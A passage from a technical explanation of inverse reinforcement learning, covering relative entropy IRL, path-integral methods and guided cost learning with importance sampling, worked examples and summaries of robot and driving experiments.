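Boularias and colleagues tested their method on three tasks. In the racetrack task, each of the 5,100 states combined a car's position with one of 25 velocities. Accelerating or braking succeeded 90% of the time at low speed but only 20% at high speed. The expert received a reward of 5 for crossing the finish line and -1 for leaving the track. The main competing method was a maximum-entropy method that first learned the dynamics from random trajectories. With ten demonstrations, both methods produced nearly optimal driving. The dynamics were easy to learn because the competing method was given the states that could follow each action and had to estimate only the probability of success.

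The second task was a 50 × 50 grid on which a move succeeded 70% of the time. The goal in one corner had a reward of 1, and each other cell had a one-in-three chance of having a reward of −1. Each of the ten demonstrations lasted 100 steps and started at a random position. Ten more trajectories of uniformly random actions were enough for relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward similar to the expert's. The comparison method did not learn that the goal had a high reward, and its policy received an average reward of zero. Boularias and colleagues attributed this mainly to the random starting positions, which made the learned dynamics inaccurate.

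Ten random walks are very few, because importance weights degenerate quickly over 100 steps. However, the researchers judged each learned reward by computing its optimal policy with the true dynamics, and multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change that policy. In the field example, any positive θ leads to route A. A method can therefore badly misjudge how strongly the expert cares and still do well on this test.

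The gridworld result also doesn't show that sampling beats planning with a good model of the dynamics. In *Density Matching Reward Learning*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2016) found that on a different grid, 32 × 32 with a linear reward, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning did worse than their own sample-based method, which did worse than two methods that plan with such a model.

Ball-in-a-cup is a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Boularias and colleagues recorded 17 human movements and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. They altered the other seven slightly so that the ball missed, and started the policy search from these. The reward had 290 features, made from 29 measurements in ten overlapping time windows. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a catch every time in all three runs. This is encouraging for a continuous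 task without an accurate model, but one of the measurements was whether the ball was in the cup, which was also the criterion for success, and the search began close to a human throw.

### Path-integral methods

Uniformly random actions rarely produce anything useful on a robot arm, so another group of methods samples near the demonstrations. These methods draw on path-integral control, which computes good controls by averaging over many noisy runs. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, considered a system whose controls u have Gaussian noise with covariance Σ_ε and an effort cost of ½uᵀRu. They assumed that λR⁻¹ = Σ_ε for some constant λ, so noisier controls are penalized less. Then the paths that result from optimal control follow a maximum-entropy distribution, with probability proportional to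 exp(-S(τ)/λ), where S(τ) is the total cost of path τ.

They then replaced the partition function with a plain sum over sampled trajectories, including the demonstrations:

P(τ) = exp(-S(τ)/λ) / Σ_k exp(-S(τ_k)/λ)

The sum leaves out the factor 1/q(τ). In a simulation, they perturbed the policy behind a single demonstration 50 times and estimated six cost weights for a point moving in a plane. After each fit, they added the trajectory that was optimal under the current cost and fitted again, so the sample set was fixed only within each round. They reported that the estimate improved over the rounds, but called the results preliminary and did not compare them with other methods.

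Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, emphasised that such a method needs only locally optimal demonstrations, meaning that an expert's movement has to be better than similar movements. They added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, and obtained a convex problem. They used the method to learn how an arm with spare joints should choose among postures that put the hand in the same place, and to learn costs for planning grasps. They reported better results than earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings.

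Dropping the weights is harmless if the samples are spread evenly over every trajectory that matters, but samples near a demonstration are not. Suppose an expert's action a varies around zero with variance v, and the cost is ka²/2. The maximum-entropy fit gives k = 1/v. If the samples are normal around zero with variance s² and carry no weights, the fit converges to

k = 1/v - 1/s²

With v = 1 and s² = 10, k is 0.9 instead of 1, a small error. With s² = 2 it is only 0.5, and with s² = 1 it is 0, so the fitted cost is flat. If the samples vary less than the demonstrations, k is negative and the fitted cost rewards deviations. A cost that is too flat also leads to behaviour that is too variable, which is consistent with the overestimated variance that Finn and colleagues found without the weights.

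Local samples can also lack the information needed to learn the cost. If neither the demonstration nor any sample comes near an obstacle, the obstacle feature is the same for all of them and the data cannot determine its weight. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) tested a 2010 forerunner of Kalakrishnan's method with 20 fixed samples around one demonstration. They compared it with Aghasadeghi and Bretl's approach and their own new method, both of which add optimal trajectories as the cost changes. The tasks were to steer a point past obstacles and to move a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm. The table gives the true cost of the resulting movement as a multiple of the demonstration's.

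| Task | 20 fixed samples | Aghasadeghi and Bretl | Mehrdad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 obstacle | 3.6 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Point, 4 obstacles | 12.5 | 11.8 | 1.19 |
| Point, 5 obstacles | 12.3 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| Kuka arm | 42.4 | 1.18 | 1.14 |

With fixed samples, the point did not learn to avoid obstacles and the arm hardly moved. Mehrdad and colleagues traced this to two opposing features, one pulling towards the goal and the other towards the starting position, which the fit failed to balance. They observed that their own sample set for the arm included paths straight through the obstacles, which local perturbations could not have produced. They wrote all three implementations themselves. Their method differs from the two older ones in more than its samples, so the fairest comparison is between the first two columns, which cover the older methods. They describe those two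 as otherwise very similar, and adding samples turned failure into success on three of the four tasks.

### Candidate trajectories in driving

Researchers who model drivers often use a fixed set in a different form. A car on a road has only a few sensible options over the next few seconds, so a program can list candidates and search for a reward that makes the human's choice probable. *Driving with Style* (2019), for example, defines the partition function as a sum over the policies that a motion planner samples in one planning cycle. In *Planning on the fast lane* (2020), the planner runs once before training, with a randomly initialised reward, and stores its candidates in a buffer so that training needs no further planning. The recorded human trajectory may not be among the candidates, so the nearest candidate takes its place.

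Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *HAD-Gen*, still use candidates without importance weights. They sort recorded drivers into aggressive, normal and cautious groups and learn a separate reward for each. For every human trajectory, they generate a number of alternatives from the same initial state, using polynomials for the positions along and across the lane. The reward weights then maximise

Σ over human trajectories ζ of [θ·f(ζ) - log Σ_i exp(θ·f(ζ_i))]

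where the ζ_i are the candidates for that trajectory. The human trajectory itself is absent from the inner sum, so its supposed probability can exceed one. If the human trajectories were consistently smoother than all their candidates, the objective would keep improving as the weight on smoothness grew. Including the human trajectory in the sum limits its probability to one, though the weights can still grow without bound if it beats every candidate.

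Wang and colleagues trained policies on the learned rewards, and these policies reached their goals in 91% of generalisation tests and collided in 7%. These figures measure the whole system, including two further stages of reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the rewards are.

### How the candidates change the reward

The table below shows the effect of the candidate set for the four routes. Each row fits θ to the same demonstrations, which average 0.3 muddy cells, using an unweighted sum over a different candidate set. The last column gives the average number of muddy cells for an agent that follows the maximum-entropy model with the fitted θ and can choose any of the four routes.

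| Candidates | Fitted θ | Average mud with all routes open |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.43 | 0.30 |
| A, B | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| A, D | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Six A, two B, one C, one D | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| One A, two B, three C, four D | 2.02 | 0.15 |
| B, C, D | Grows without limit | Tends to 0 |

If most candidates follow the expert's favourite route, the expert seems almost indifferent to mud, because the candidates are already nearly as clean as the demonstrations. Many muddy candidates make the expert seem more averse to mud. Replacing a demonstration with its nearest candidate also changes the estimate. If only A and B are available, replacing the one C demonstration with B lowers the demonstrations' average mud from 0.3 to 0.2 and raises θ from 0.85 to 1.39.

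When the reward has several features, a poor set of candidate trajectories can distort both the relative weights of the features and their overall scale. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes path-integral methods as scalable but sensitive to the choice of samples.

### When a fixed sampler is good enough

A fixed candidate set is easiest to justify when the planner that will use the reward chooses from the same kind of candidates. A trajectory missing from the set then does little harm, because the planner cannot select it. The risk is greater with reinforcement learning, which searches for any behaviour with high reward, including behaviour unlike any candidate. Mehrdad and colleagues point out that a trajectory outside the set may be more probable under the learned cost than the demonstration. One can check for this by optimising a trajectory for the learned cost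 and comparing it with the demonstration. If the new trajectory has a lower cost but is clearly worse, the set was inadequate.

Even a sampler that covers every trajectory becomes less efficient as the cost gets sharper. With uniform draws over the four routes, the effective sample size is 100% of the draws at θ = 0, 52% at θ = 1 and 40% at the fitted value of 1.43. It cannot fall below 25% because there are only four routes. With a million routes and a cost that strongly favoured one of them, it would approach one in a million. Fixed samplers therefore work best with short episodes, mild preferences and costs with few parameters. A neural network can assign a low cost to trajectories unlike any sample, and the sampled loss would not correct this. Finn and colleagues found that adapting the sampling policy was crucial on complex robots, particularly when the cost was a neural network.

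## Guided cost learning: updating the policy and the cost in turn

Guided cost learning replaces the fixed sampler with a policy that improves during learning. Finn and colleagues trained this policy to minimise the current cost while keeping its actions varied, which brings its trajectories closer to the ideal sampling distribution. They estimated Z from these trajectories. The method returns both the learned cost and the trained policy.

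### One round of the algorithm

Learning starts with a set of demonstrations, an untrained cost function and a controller, as roboticists call a policy that issues motor commands. The first controller can act at random or roughly track the average demonstration. Each round then has four steps:

1. Run the current controller a few times and record the trajectories.
2. Add them to a store that holds all trajectories from earlier rounds.
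3. Update the cost function by gradient descent, using the demonstrations and the store.
4. Improve the controller against the new cost, using the latest trajectories, and limit how far it can move from the previous controller.

Step 3 consists of many small gradient steps. For each one, the program draws a random batch of demonstrations and a random batch of stored trajectories, adds the demonstrations to the stored batch and computes the importance weights. It then multiplies each trajectory's cost gradient by 1/N for each of the N demonstrations and by -w_j/Σw for each sample. In the field example, the batch is D, A, C, B, C, leaving out the added demonstrations for now. Route A has 78% of the total weight, so the samples raise its cost with a factor of 0.78. Eight of the ten demonstrations follow A and lower its cost with a combined factor of 0.8, so the two effects almost cancel.

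The cost of a single step has the form

c_θ(x, u) = ‖Ay + b‖² + w_u‖u‖²

where x is the robot's state, u is the vector of motor torques, w_u is a fixed weight and y is the output of a neural network that takes x as its input. In the simulated experiments, the cost functions had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. The networks had only one or two hidden layers, and a reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, found the word "deep" in its title disappointing for that reason.

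### Improving the controller

Step 4 looks for the sampling policy q that minimises

E_q[c_θ(τ)] - H(q)

This is the expected cost minus the entropy. Adding log Z, which doesn't depend on q, gives D(q‖p), the KL divergence from the sampling policy to the maximum-entropy model. Minimising the objective therefore brings q closer to the ideal sampler.

Finn and colleagues adapted a method that Levine and Abbeel had published in 2014. Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, explain how it works. At each time step t the controller draws a torque from a normal distribution:

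u_t ~ N(K_t x_t + k_t, C_t)

The vector k_t is a planned command, the matrix K_t sets how strongly the controller reacts to the state, and C_t is the covariance of the noise. To improve the controller, the program first fits a linear model to the latest runs, which predicts the next state from the current state and torque at each time step, and approximates the cost by a quadratic function. A backward pass through the time steps then gives the best controller for these approximations in closed form. The noise covariance C_t is the inverse of the second derivative of the remaining cost with respect to the torque, so the controller varies its actions more where doing so raises the remaining cost less.

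The state had 26 numbers in one of the simulated tasks and up to 40 on the real robot, far too many to fit a linear model from only five runs. Levine and colleagues added data to the latest runs from neighbouring time steps and earlier rounds, where the dynamics are usually similar.

A linear model is only accurate near the recorded runs, so the method requires the divergence D(q‖q̂) from the previous policy q̂ to stay below a limit ε. If η is the Lagrange multiplier for this limit, setting the derivative to zero gives

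q(τ) ∝ [q̂(τ)^η exp(-c_θ(τ))]^(1/(1+η))

The new policy lies between the old policy and the model. It equals the model when η is zero and stays close to the old policy when η is large. Suppose the sampling policy in the field takes the four routes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, as before, and θ is 1. One update with η = 1 changes these probabilities to 0.34, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.15. The divergence from the model falls from 1.16 to 0.28, and the effective sample size rises from 22% to 69% of the draws.

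Further updates with the cost function held fixed bring the policy closer to the model, in which route A has a probability of 64%. Without the entropy term, the update becomes q(τ) ∝ q̂(τ) exp(-c_θ(τ)/η), and each repetition concentrates the policy more on the lowest-cost route. After ten repetitions with η = 1, the policy takes route A 99.99% of the time and is almost useless for estimating the other terms of Z.

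The limit ε also changes from round to round. Levine and colleagues compare the improvement that the linear model predicted with the improvement that the robot achieved:

new ε = ε × predicted / [2 × (predicted - achieved)]

If the model predicted that the cost would fall by 10 and it fell by 6, the limit on the step grows by a quarter. If the cost fell by only 2, the limit shrinks by more than a third. In guided cost learning the cost function itself changes between rounds, and this change could be mistaken for an improvement or a failure of the controller. Finn and colleagues therefore measured both the predicted and the actual changes in cost with the preceding cost function, which the controller update had used. They add that the limit keeps the controller from overfitting to poor early estimates of the cost.

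### Why the cost update sits inside the policy search

Many earlier methods nest the two searches the other way round, solving the whole planning problem for every candidate cost function and then comparing the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations. On a real robot this would take far too long. Suppose that finding a good controller takes 20 rounds of five runs, that each run lasts five seconds, and that fitting the cost takes 1,000 gradient steps. A new policy search for every gradient step would require 100,000 runs, or nearly six days of continuous movement. Taking the gradient steps between the rounds of a single policy search would require only 100 runs, or just over eight minutes of movement.

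Importance weights make this possible because they correct for a controller that isn't optimal for the current cost. Gleave and Toyer note that a few steps of reinforcement learning after each cost update can be enough. However, the correction only works while the controller stays reasonably close to the model.

Updating the policy and the cost in turn also helps correct errors in the cost function that a fixed set of samples would not reveal. If the network assigns a low cost to a bad movement, the next policy update shifts towards that movement, the robot records some examples of it, and the next cost update raises its cost.

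### Weights for trajectories from several controllers

After a few rounds, the store contains trajectories from several controllers, so Finn and colleagues weight them as samples from a mixture. They call the average of the probabilities that all k controllers give a trajectory a fusion distribution. With z_j as the reciprocal of this average, the loss is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i c_θ(τ_i) + log [(1/M) Σ_j z_j exp(-c_θ(τ_j))], where z_j = 1/[(1/k) Σ_κ q_κ(τ_j)]

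Dividing by the average of the policies' probabilities gives a trajectory the same weight whichever policy produced it. Suppose the store contains one route from the original sampling policy in the field and one from a later policy that matches the model at θ = 1. If we divide by the route's probability under the policy that produced it, route A has a weight of 10 when it comes from the original policy and 1.55 when it comes from the later one. If we divide by the average of the two probabilities, its weight is 2.69 in both cases, and the variance of the estimate of Z falls from 2.08 to 0.29.

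*Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators* (2015) gives a theorem that dividing by the average of the sampling distributions' densities never gives a higher variance than dividing by the density of the distribution each sample came from. *Optimality in importance sampling* describes this average as the best denominator when every distribution supplies the same number of samples.

These results don't cover the case where later distributions depend on earlier samples, as they do here. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2009) proposed this kind of recycling as a general statistical technique and left its convergence as an open problem. *Consistent Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling and Controlled Diffusions* (2018) points out that the estimates are in general no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, or even consistent, because adaptation makes samples from different rounds dependent.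 It also notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five runs in each of 20 rounds require about 2,000 probability evaluations, which take negligible time compared with running a robot.

The demonstrations need weights too, because the program adds them to the samples. Finn and colleagues estimated the demonstrations' density by fitting a single Gaussian, which works well if people perform the task in roughly one way. But if half of them pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half one metre to the right, each with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the Gaussian peaks at the obstacle and underestimates the density of the actual demonstrations by a factor of about eight. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) suggests using the current cost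 model as the density estimate instead, which leads to the adversarial reading of the method.

### Why the loss can fall without limit

Adding the demonstrations to the samples also prevents the sampled loss from falling without limit, which happened earlier when θ grew and the batch contained no route A. With a neural network, this failure happens differently because the network can change the cost of one route while leaving the others almost unchanged. Suppose the costs start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the batch is D, D, C, B, C, and training lowers only the cost of route A. Eight of the ten demonstrations follow A, so the first term of the loss falls by 0.8 for each unit that A's cost falls. The second term doesn't change because A is not in the batch.

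| Cost of route A | Loss from the samples | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.21 | 0.74 |
| -1 | -1.01 | 0.69 |
| -10 | -8.21 | 2.30 |
| -100 | -80.21 | 20.30 |

The exact loss soon starts to rise, because Z includes route A. The sampled loss keeps falling, so gradient descent would continue forever. The cost function that Finn and colleagues used is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, but the network can still produce the same effect on the loss by raising the cost of B, C and D.

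If the batch includes a demonstration of A, each unit cut from A's cost lowers the first term by 0.8 but eventually raises the second by almost 1. The loss stops falling when A's share of the estimated Z reaches 0.8, the same as its share of the demonstrations.

The same protection holds for any cost function. Suppose a batch of M samples contains all the demonstrations in the first term. The estimate of Z is at least as large as the contribution of any single demonstration i, so

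log Ẑ ≥ -c_θ(τ_i) + log(z_i/M)

Averaging this inequality over the demonstrations and adding their mean cost shows that the loss is never lower than the mean of log(z_i/M), which doesn't depend on θ. The argument requires the same demonstrations in both terms. Having similar trajectories in the store isn't enough, because a small random batch may miss them.

### Two regularisers

A loss with a lower bound can still have many poor solutions. A network with thousands of parameters can easily separate a few dozen demonstrations from the samples without learning anything useful about the task. According to Finn and colleagues, penalizing parameter size often doesn't help enough, because different parameters can have very different effects on the cost. They added two penalties on how the cost changes along a trajectory.

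The first encourages the cost to change at a constant rate:

g_lcr(τ) = Σ_t [(c_θ(x_{t+1}) - c_θ(x_t)) - (c_θ(x_t) - c_θ(x_{t-1}))]²

The smoothness penalty applies to both demonstrations and samples. It takes the change in cost from each step to the next, and sums the squared differences between consecutive changes. Costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 at successive steps therefore give a penalty of zero, while costs of 10, 9, 9 and 2 give 1² + 7² = 50. A smooth cost is easier for a controller to follow because the controller update relies on a local quadratic approximation.

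The other penalty applies only to demonstrations and encourages the cost to fall as the task progresses:

g_mono(τ) = Σ_t [max(0, c_θ(x_t) - c_θ(x_{t-1}) - 1)]²

Finn and colleagues describe this as encouraging a strict decrease in cost. However, the printed formula penalises only increases of more than 1 per step, so a cost that stays level or rises slowly is not penalised. The idea suits tasks such as inserting a peg, where a good demonstration gets steadily closer to a goal. It would be much less suitable for tasks such as stirring, where the same states recur.

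*Guided Cost Learning* tested both penalties on two simulated arm tasks, reaching for a target and inserting a peg, with two ways of initialising the controller for each. The constant-rate penalty improved performance in all four settings, and without it the arm failed to insert the peg. The penalty on rising costs helped in three.

### A test with a known answer

In the simulated point-mass experiment where they tried dropping the importance weights, Finn and colleagues also measured how far the full method's behaviour was from the true distribution of the demonstrations. They could do this because the 40 demonstrations, which travelled to the origin from four starting positions, came from known Gaussian distributions. The KL divergence, summed over 100 time steps, was 230.66 when the importance weights used the true density of the demonstrations and 272.71, or 18% higher, when they used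 the estimated density.

Dropping the weights made the variance much too large. Keeping the weights and removing the entropy term from the controller update left the mean trajectory about right, but the variance fell to zero. The calculation with the four routes shows the same collapse.

Finn and colleagues describe the result with true densities as very close to the true distribution, but an average divergence of 2.3 per step is not especially small in absolute terms. Two one-dimensional normal distributions of equal width have this divergence when their means are about 2.1 standard deviations apart, although here the difference is spread over several dimensions. The test is better evidence that the weights and the entropy term are both necessary than that the method recovers a distribution precisely. It also favours the Gaussian estimate, because the demonstrations were Gaussian.

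### Simulated tasks

The main simulated comparison used three tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 centimetres deep with a seven-joint arm. The cost function received the raw state instead of hand-designed features. Finn and colleagues compared their method with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the path-integral method of Kalakrishnan and colleagues, extending both older methods to neural-network costs. The older methods drew samples either from a controller that explored randomly around the starting state or from one fitted to the demonstrations.

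Guided cost learning took five samples per round and generally learned harder tasks than the two older methods. Giving those methods more samples generally did not help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution. If a random controller almost never gets the peg near the hole, a hundred runs provide little more information about the cost function for inserting it than twenty do.

The demonstrations came from policies trained with Levine and Abbeel's method, which guided cost learning also uses to improve its controller. The learner could therefore probably represent the expert's behaviour well, which might not be true if the demonstrators were human.

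### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues ran their real-robot experiments on a PR2, a research robot, controlling the torques of one seven-joint arm 20 times a second for five seconds. People demonstrated each task by moving the arm by hand. Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the better of the two older methods in simulation. Both methods used neural-network costs and the same regularisers, and both started from a controller that roughly tracked the average demonstration.

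In the first task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. A run counted as a success if the plate was in the correct slot and unbroken. Finn and colleagues also tried to write a cost function for this task by hand, but the resulting movement was fast and aggressive and cracked a plate.

In the second task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another. The robot's state did not include the position of the target cup, so the cost function had to extract it from camera images. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input, first processed the images, following *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (2015). Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a cost directly from pixels, but the problem was too underdetermined. The score was the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, so 80% means 12 almonds.

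| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy | Jointly trained policy | Policy re-optimised from the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no neural network | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Guided cost learning's advantage over relative entropy did not come from using more samples. To learn the dish-placing cost, guided cost learning used 90 runs and relative entropy used 100. Finn and colleagues tested pouring with a neural network at two cup positions. Guided cost learning used 75 runs at one and 130 at the other, while relative entropy used 150 at each. The last row of the table shows that the adaptive sampler was not sufficient by itself. That test used a simpler cost, quadratic in the state, which apparently could not express what pouring requires.

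### Why the policy did better than its own cost

In the pouring task, the jointly trained policy got about 13 of the 15 almonds into the cup. When Finn and colleagues fixed the learned cost and optimised a new policy for it, that policy got only about five in. The difference is large, though its exact size is uncertain because there were just two cup positions.

The fact that many cost functions can explain the same behaviour would not alone produce such a difference. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that guided cost learning, after some modifications, identifies *some* cost function that gives the observed policy. A cost of this kind for the pouring task should have produced good pouring again when optimised, even if it was not the cost that the human had in mind, but the learned cost did not.

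Finn and colleagues attribute the problem to the sampling distribution. They describe the learned cost as local, meaning it explains the demonstrations only near the trajectories that the controller visited. Suppose the controller in the field never takes route D, and no demonstration does either. The cost of D then has no effect on the sampled loss, and a neural network might assign it -3. If routes A, B and C cost 0, 1 and 2, the maximum-entropy model gives D a probability of 93%. A controller that stays near the demonstrated routes would not find D's low cost, but a new policy search might, and would then lead the agent through three muddy cells.

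During joint training, the robot also practised with the cup in its new position, and the new runs continued to correct the cost. The re-optimised policy was trained with a fixed cost. Finn and colleagues suggest that the additional runs help to identify which features distinguish success from failure when the demonstrations cover only a few variations of the task.

"Guided Cost Learning" recommends keeping the policy and discarding the cost on difficult tasks. That is reasonable if the robot only has to pour almonds in one place, but not if the goal is to learn the cost itself, whether to understand the demonstrator or to train another agent. In the dish task, the learned cost could also train successful policies for other target positions. But the pouring experiment shows that a successful policy is weak evidence that the cost learned with it is accurate.

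### What replaced the parts

Researchers have replaced most of the method's components since these 2016 experiments. The controller was the easiest to change, because the estimate of Z works with any policy whose probabilities are known. For cooperative driving, *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) kept the importance weights but sampled from a planner based on Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of possible manoeuvres.

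Gleave and Toyer point out that guided cost learning needed several special measures in practice, including mixing demonstrations into the samples and using a cost function and regularisers suited to reaching a goal. They present adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which compares single steps, as a successor that needs fewer of these measures and no importance sampling. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises a concern about the computation needed to process every stored trajectory at each update. It applies Mehrdad and colleagues' method to human arm movements, scaling each trajectory's influence by its estimated optimality.

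Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced both the controller and the loss. They wanted to update the cost after every new demonstration, which is difficult when the loss contains the logarithm of a sum over all samples. They showed that, if the costs and sampling densities are bounded, the sampled loss is at most a constant plus

(mean cost of the demonstrations) - (mean cost of the samples)

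This expression has no importance weights and is easy to update one trajectory at a time, but the bound can be loose. For the original sampling policy in the field at θ = 1, it is about 2.6, while the exact loss is 0.74. With that policy fixed, the new expression is 0.3θ - 2θ = -1.7θ, so minimising it makes θ grow without limit. It gives sensible answers only if the policy adapts quickly enough for the difference to shrink. Ghanem and colleagues update the policy after every change in the cost and penalise large changes in the parameters.

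For the policy, they used model predictive path integral control, which replans at every time step by averaging over many noisy simulated runs. They used the same sampler in guided cost learning and in the adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL, and trained each on a single expert trajectory. A score of 1 means the policy earned as much reward as the expert.

| Task | Guided cost learning | GAIL | AIRL | Ghanem and colleagues |
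|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah | -0.23 | -0.52 | -0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Guided cost learning and the two adversarial methods differ by less than the variation between runs, which suggests that the choice of loss matters less when the sampler is the same. But the scores average the reward over all training episodes, which favours methods that learn quickly over slower ones that reach the same level. Like the 84.7% in the pouring task, the scores also measure how policies behaved during training, not whether a new policy could learn the task from the finished cost.

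In robot manipulation, where the method began, some researchers now avoid sampling new trajectories. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) gives two examples of inverse reinforcement learning in this field. Inverse KKT searches for a cost under which the demonstrations satisfy the conditions for a constrained optimum. SPRINQL learns a value function from stored demonstrations of mixed quality, without adversarial training or further interaction with the environment.

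## What the alternating updates optimise and when they converge

The two updates in guided cost learning act on the same function, although their goals seem different. The cost update makes the demonstrations more probable, while the policy update minimises the expected cost minus the entropy. Most of the theory about when such methods converge starts from this shared function.

### One function behind both updates

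Write p_θ for the maximum-entropy model with cost c_θ, so that log p_θ(τ) = -c_θ(τ) - log Z. For any sampling policy q,

D(q‖p_θ) = E_q[log q(τ) - log p_θ(τ)] = -H(q) + E_q[c_θ(τ)] + log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide. Therefore

log Z = max_q { H(q) - E_q[c_θ(τ)] }

This is the variational form of log Z. Every policy q gives a lower bound that is below log Z by exactly D(q‖p_θ). In the field at θ = 1, the policy that takes the four routes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has an entropy of 1.280 and an expected cost of 2, so the bound is -0.720. Log Z is 0.440, so the gap is 1.160. The single controller update described earlier, with η = 1, reduces the gap to 0.28.

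Substituting the variational form into the maximum-likelihood loss gives

min_θ max_q { (1/N) Σ_i c_θ(τ_i) - E_q[c_θ(τ)] + H(q) }

The alternating updates form a two-player game. One player chooses a cost function that gives the demonstrations low cost and the policy's trajectories high cost. The other chooses the policy, lowering its expected cost while keeping its entropy high.

If the cost is linear in its features, the payoff is linear in θ and concave in q, and the order of play doesn't affect the value. If we choose the policy first and its average mud differs from the expert's 0.3, some θ makes the payoff arbitrarily negative. The best policy therefore has the highest entropy among those that match the expert's average. Ziebart and colleagues originally posed the problem in this form. At the fitted θ of 1.434, both orders give 0.699, which is both the loss and the entropy of the fitted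 distribution. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) proved the corresponding duality for linear rewards in endless episodes with discounting. With a neural network, the payoff is no longer convex in θ, and the two orders can give different values.

The game can also handle random dynamics if we change the entropy term. With random dynamics, a trajectory's entropy has one part from the agent's choices and one from the transitions, and Gleave and Toyer show that maximising their sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Keeping only the first part, the causal entropy, removes this bias. In their example of the risky shortcut, a policy that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy takes the shortcut with a probability of about 10^-22, because the shortcut's expected reward is 50.5 below that of the safe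 path.

### What the importance weights add

The logarithm of a single importance weight is -c_θ(τ) - log q(τ). Its average over q is H(q) - E_q[c_θ(τ)], which is the variational bound on log Z. The expected value of a one-sample estimate of log Z therefore equals this bound.

Averaging several weights before taking the logarithm tightens the bound. The mean of M + 1 weights equals the average of the M + 1 means obtained by leaving out each weight in turn. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of that average is at least the average of the logarithms of those means, so the expected value of log Ẑ never falls as M grows. In the field, the expected value is -0.72 with one draw, -0.34 with two, 0.05 with five and 0.42 with a hundred.

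The gradient improves in a similar way. With one draw the weight cancels, and the cost update compares the demonstrations with an unweighted sample. Many algorithms use the unweighted mean for larger batches too. That mean is correct if q already equals the model, because every weight is then the same. Otherwise, extra samples reduce its noise but not its bias. The true value of expected mud is 0.507. With the original policy, the unweighted estimate averages 2.0 for any number of draws, while the weighted estimate averages 1.57 with two draws and 0.53 with a hundred.

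Pinsker's inequality limits the bias of the unweighted mean to R√(D(q‖p_θ)/2), where R is the range of the quantity being averaged. With R = 3, a gap of 1.160 allows a bias of up to 2.28 muddy cells, and the actual bias is 1.49. A gap of 0.28 allows up to 1.12, and the actual bias is 0.67. We can drop the weights only once the policy is nearly perfect.

If the policy is not close, dropping the weights can make the learned cost much worse. For a fixed q, the payoff of the game is only a lower bound on the loss, so reducing it need not reduce the loss. With the original policy, the payoff is 1.28 - 1.7θ. As θ goes from 2 to 5, the payoff falls from -2.12 to -7.22, while the exact loss rises from 0.745 to 1.507. The cost has changed while the policy has stayed fixed, and only further policy updates can correct the gradient's direction.

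Sometimes the gap cannot close because no available policy can represent the model. Finn and colleagues observe in their paper on generative adversarial networks that a policy trained this way tends to concentrate on some of the low-cost trajectories instead of spreading over all of them. The unweighted mean then stays biased. Importance weights can still correct the bias if the policy gives the other low-cost trajectories enough probability to appear in the sample.

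### Solving the policy fully for every cost

The schedule that follows the mathematics most closely finds the optimal policy for the current cost, takes one gradient step on the cost, and repeats. Gleave and Toyer present it as dual ascent, a standard method for constrained optimisation. The gap is zero at every cost update, so no importance weights are needed. With a linear cost and small enough steps, θ converges to the optimum, as it did in the sequence 1, 1.207, 1.302. But every gradient step requires a complete policy search.

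This schedule also relies on the entropy term. Without that term, the optimal policy takes route A whenever θ is positive and route D whenever θ is negative. Suppose the cost step is 0.1. Each time the policy takes A, it crosses 0.3 fewer muddy cells than the expert's average, and θ falls by 0.03. When θ drops below zero, the policy switches to D, crosses 2.7 more muddy cells than the expert's average, and θ rises by 0.27. The policy keeps alternating this way, taking A nine times for every D. Averaged over rounds, it matches the expert's 0.3 muddy cells, but no single round's policy does, and θ stays close to zero.

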